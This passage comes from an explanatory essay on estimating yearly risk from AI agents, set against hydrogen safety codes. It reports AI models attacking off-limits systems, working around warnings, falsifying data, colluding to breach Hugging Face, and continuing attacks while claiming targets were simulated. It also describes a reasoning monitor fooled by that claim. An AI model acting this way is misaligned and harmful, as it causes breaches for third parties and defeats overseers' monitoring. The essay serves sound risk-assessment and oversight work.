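| Attacked the off-limits system | 55.4% | 0% |
| Worked around a warning | 64% | 19% |
| Falsified data | 36% | 0.17% |
| Misbehaved seriously in replayed coding tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |

Sol's rates differ by a factor of nearly 500, and none of them is simply its failure rate. Engineers use rough estimates to rank the parts of a hydrogen store, but these estimates don't rank the models consistently, because AISI's test reverses the order. This may be partly because Astra is the stronger hacker, and a model can only complete an attack it is capable of.

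### From a test run to a yearly risk

A code can base a separation distance directly on a valve's leak frequency because the valve does much the same thing in every yard, but an agent's behaviour can change with one sentence of its instructions. OpenAI reports that Astra behaved this way in 60 of 499 AISI simulations (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. The 12% rate is well below the 29.2% in the press report, perhaps because the two figures cover different sets of runs. To estimate a failure rate, an analyst would need to know how often real users give clear limits, set nearly impossible tasks, or leave an agent connected to systems it doesn't need.

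Exposure matters as much as the rate. At a million such tasks a year, the 0.063% rate in OpenAI's replayed tasks would mean about 630 serious cases. OpenAI reserves its highest severity level for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan, and it found none in the 54,218 tasks. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about 55 per million tasks. This bound assumes that OpenAI's automated monitor would detect such plans.

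None of these measurements counts deaths. OpenAI's second-highest level covers behaviour a user would strongly object to, including both uploading a sensitive file and disabling a monitoring system. The harm depends on what the agent can access and who is watching. AISI concedes that in several cases a vigilant person prevented a worse outcome that no technical barrier would reliably have stopped. Estimating a yearly risk therefore requires the probability that an unauthorised action causes a given amount of harm, and the tests provide almost no data on this.

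Developers also replace a leading AI model within months, whereas the hydrogen records for pipes pooled 160,000 metre-years from equipment that stayed much the same. AISI spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy and expected no model released in 2026 to break into it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, while Sol had failed every time.

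AISI had told the models to attack, so that test measured their ability to do so. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other limits of the test, including disabled safeguards, a small network and no human defenders. But a more capable model can do more damage when it acts without permission, so an old estimate of harm per failure may be too low even if failures become rarer. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre now advises organisations to treat cyber-risk analyses from 2025 or earlier as outdated.

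Unlike a valve, an AI model may also respond to signs that it is being tested. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of OpenAI's replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious cases than Sol, which is some evidence that its improvement is real. Apollo found the same awareness in 41% to 51% of its Astra samples, depending on how long the model could reason. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its short evaluation were not substantial evidence either way.

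A model can look too safe if it behaves well because it detects a test, or too dangerous if it attacks only because it thinks its targets are fake. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) therefore measured separately how well four earlier models could tell evaluation from real use.

Anthropic has examined the second possibility in four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it to them. In the incident Anthropic considers most serious, Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation despite strong evidence that they were real. When researchers reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the surroundings were real, the model usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. A model's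 statement that it thinks a target is fake therefore gives little assurance that it would not attack a real one.

To see how much these gaps matter, suppose that companies give agents a million tasks a year. The table below uses invented figures for the fraction of tasks that resemble AISI's simulation and the fraction of unauthorised actions that cause serious harm. The rates of unauthorised action are the 12% for unclear instructions and the 0.4% for clear ones.

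| Tasks resembling the test | Chance that an action causes serious harm | Harmful events per year at 12% | Harmful events per year at 0.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 0.12 | 0.004 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 1.2 | 0.04 |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 12 | 0.4 |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 120 | 4 |

The results range from one event in 250 years to 120 events a year. More test runs would make the 12% and 0.4% figures more precise, but the difference between them accounts for only a factor of 30 in a 30,000-fold range. Records of how people use agents, and of what happens after an unauthorised action, would reduce the uncertainty more.

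### What the Hugging Face incident adds

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal cybersecurity evaluation and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation group METR, reported that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated had exchanged messages and that about 700 had joined the attack.

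Counting agents gives a failure rate of 58%, while counting incidents gives a single event in however many comparable evaluations OpenAI had run. Counting incidents is more useful for estimating a frequency, because the agents were influencing each other, but one event is too few for a precise estimate. If comparable evaluations had been running for a year, the 95% interval would be about 0.025 to 5.6 incidents per year, a factor of more than 200.

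The incident does show that such a failure can happen in practice. It also gives reason to doubt that a thousand copies fail independently, an assumption that would make a risk estimate more reassuring. When one agent misbehaves and the rest carry on, a monitor has only that agent to stop. The harm can be much greater if hundreds join in, even if the average number of misbehaving agents per year is the same.

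The incident is also weaker evidence of frequency now, because OpenAI has since tightened its controls and replaced the model. On tasks similar to those in the incident, 43% of sampled Sol runs included some speculation about contacting other agents, compared with under 4% for Astra. This suggests an improvement on that failure, but OpenAI built the test after the incident and acknowledges that it is limited evidence about other tasks.

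Adding other known incidents gives a larger count but not a reliable rate. Anthropic found three of its four incidents by searching about 141,000 records of model activity. The fourth happened in January 2026, but nobody noticed it until August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious. Four in 481 million is about 8 in a billion, but when Anthropic simulated the conditions of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The two figures differ by a factor of 100 million because in most of the records, the model had no comparable opportunity.

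Even the outcome of a known incident can mislead. One of Anthropic's research models stopped its attack once it realised the target was real. When researchers reran the incident from various points, the model continued the attack in most of the reruns, so Anthropic thinks the good outcome may have been luck.

This evidence can't support a failure frequency. As a hydrogen committee would recognise, its best use is to identify a credible accident, in which many copies of a capable agent pursue a nearly impossible task and have an unintended route to the internet. A code could require developers to show that their containment would hold in that scenario, as EPA requires chemical plants to plan for the loss of their largest vessel.

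### How developers state the risk

Developers mostly describe the risk of autonomous failure in words. Anthropic's reports on the risk of sabotage by its models have used ratings such as "very low". In its assessment of the four incidents, Anthropic grades the models' behaviour on a colour scale from less to more concerning, which it calls subjective, and judges such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. OpenAI publishes more counts, but its main claim about Astra is that serious misbehaviour was about half as common as with Sol. Neither a verbal rating nor a relative rate can be compared with a yearly limit. AISI is more direct about its own incident and says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

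Verbal ratings avoid implying data that doesn't exist, but they hide disagreements. Two reviewers could both accept "very low" while one means 1 in 100 per year and the other 1 in 100,000. A developer could keep the word and add a range, along with the number of tasks and the conditions it assumed. Anthropic's testing before release did not reveal misbehaviour as severe as what later occurred, which is a reason to make that range wide. The company describes designing tests that represent real use as an open research problem.

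Another approach is to require a safety case instead of a number. AISI defines a safety case as a structured argument for why an AI system is safe in the specific setting where a developer trains or uses it. In 2024, AISI planned to sketch safety cases for loss of control and published a template for arguing that a model cannot carry out dangerous cyberattacks. OpenAI made its own proposal on safety cases in September 2026. After Zero Energy, it would be hard to argue that the newest models lack this ability, so a cyber safety case would have to depend on the model's behaviour and its safeguards.

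A safety case suits systematic failures because it can combine test results, design choices and limits on use, much as the software standards do. It also exposes each assumption to criticism. However, a developer may write it to justify a decision already made. A reviewer can reduce that danger by asking what evidence would defeat the argument, and by requiring a new case whenever the model or its access changes.

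Some researchers want to keep probabilities and adapt the nuclear industry's methods. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) has assessors work through a system's abilities and the areas it could affect, trace possible paths to harm, and estimate the likelihood and severity of each. This can reveal paths that a standard set of tests would miss. The data are still missing, though, so assessors have to rely on judgement for most of the likelihoods.

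Developers can test how often a monitor stops an unauthorised action and count how many agents have access to a live database. They have much less basis for estimating how often a future model will attempt something that no earlier model has tried. A rule could therefore assume that the attempt will happen and use measured probabilities for the safeguards.

Such a rule would also need to require, as MIL-STD-882E does in its second row, that the safeguards be independent of the software they protect against. When Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught its incidents, its new live monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour. Another monitor, which reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's repeated claim to be in a simulation led the monitor to the same conclusion.
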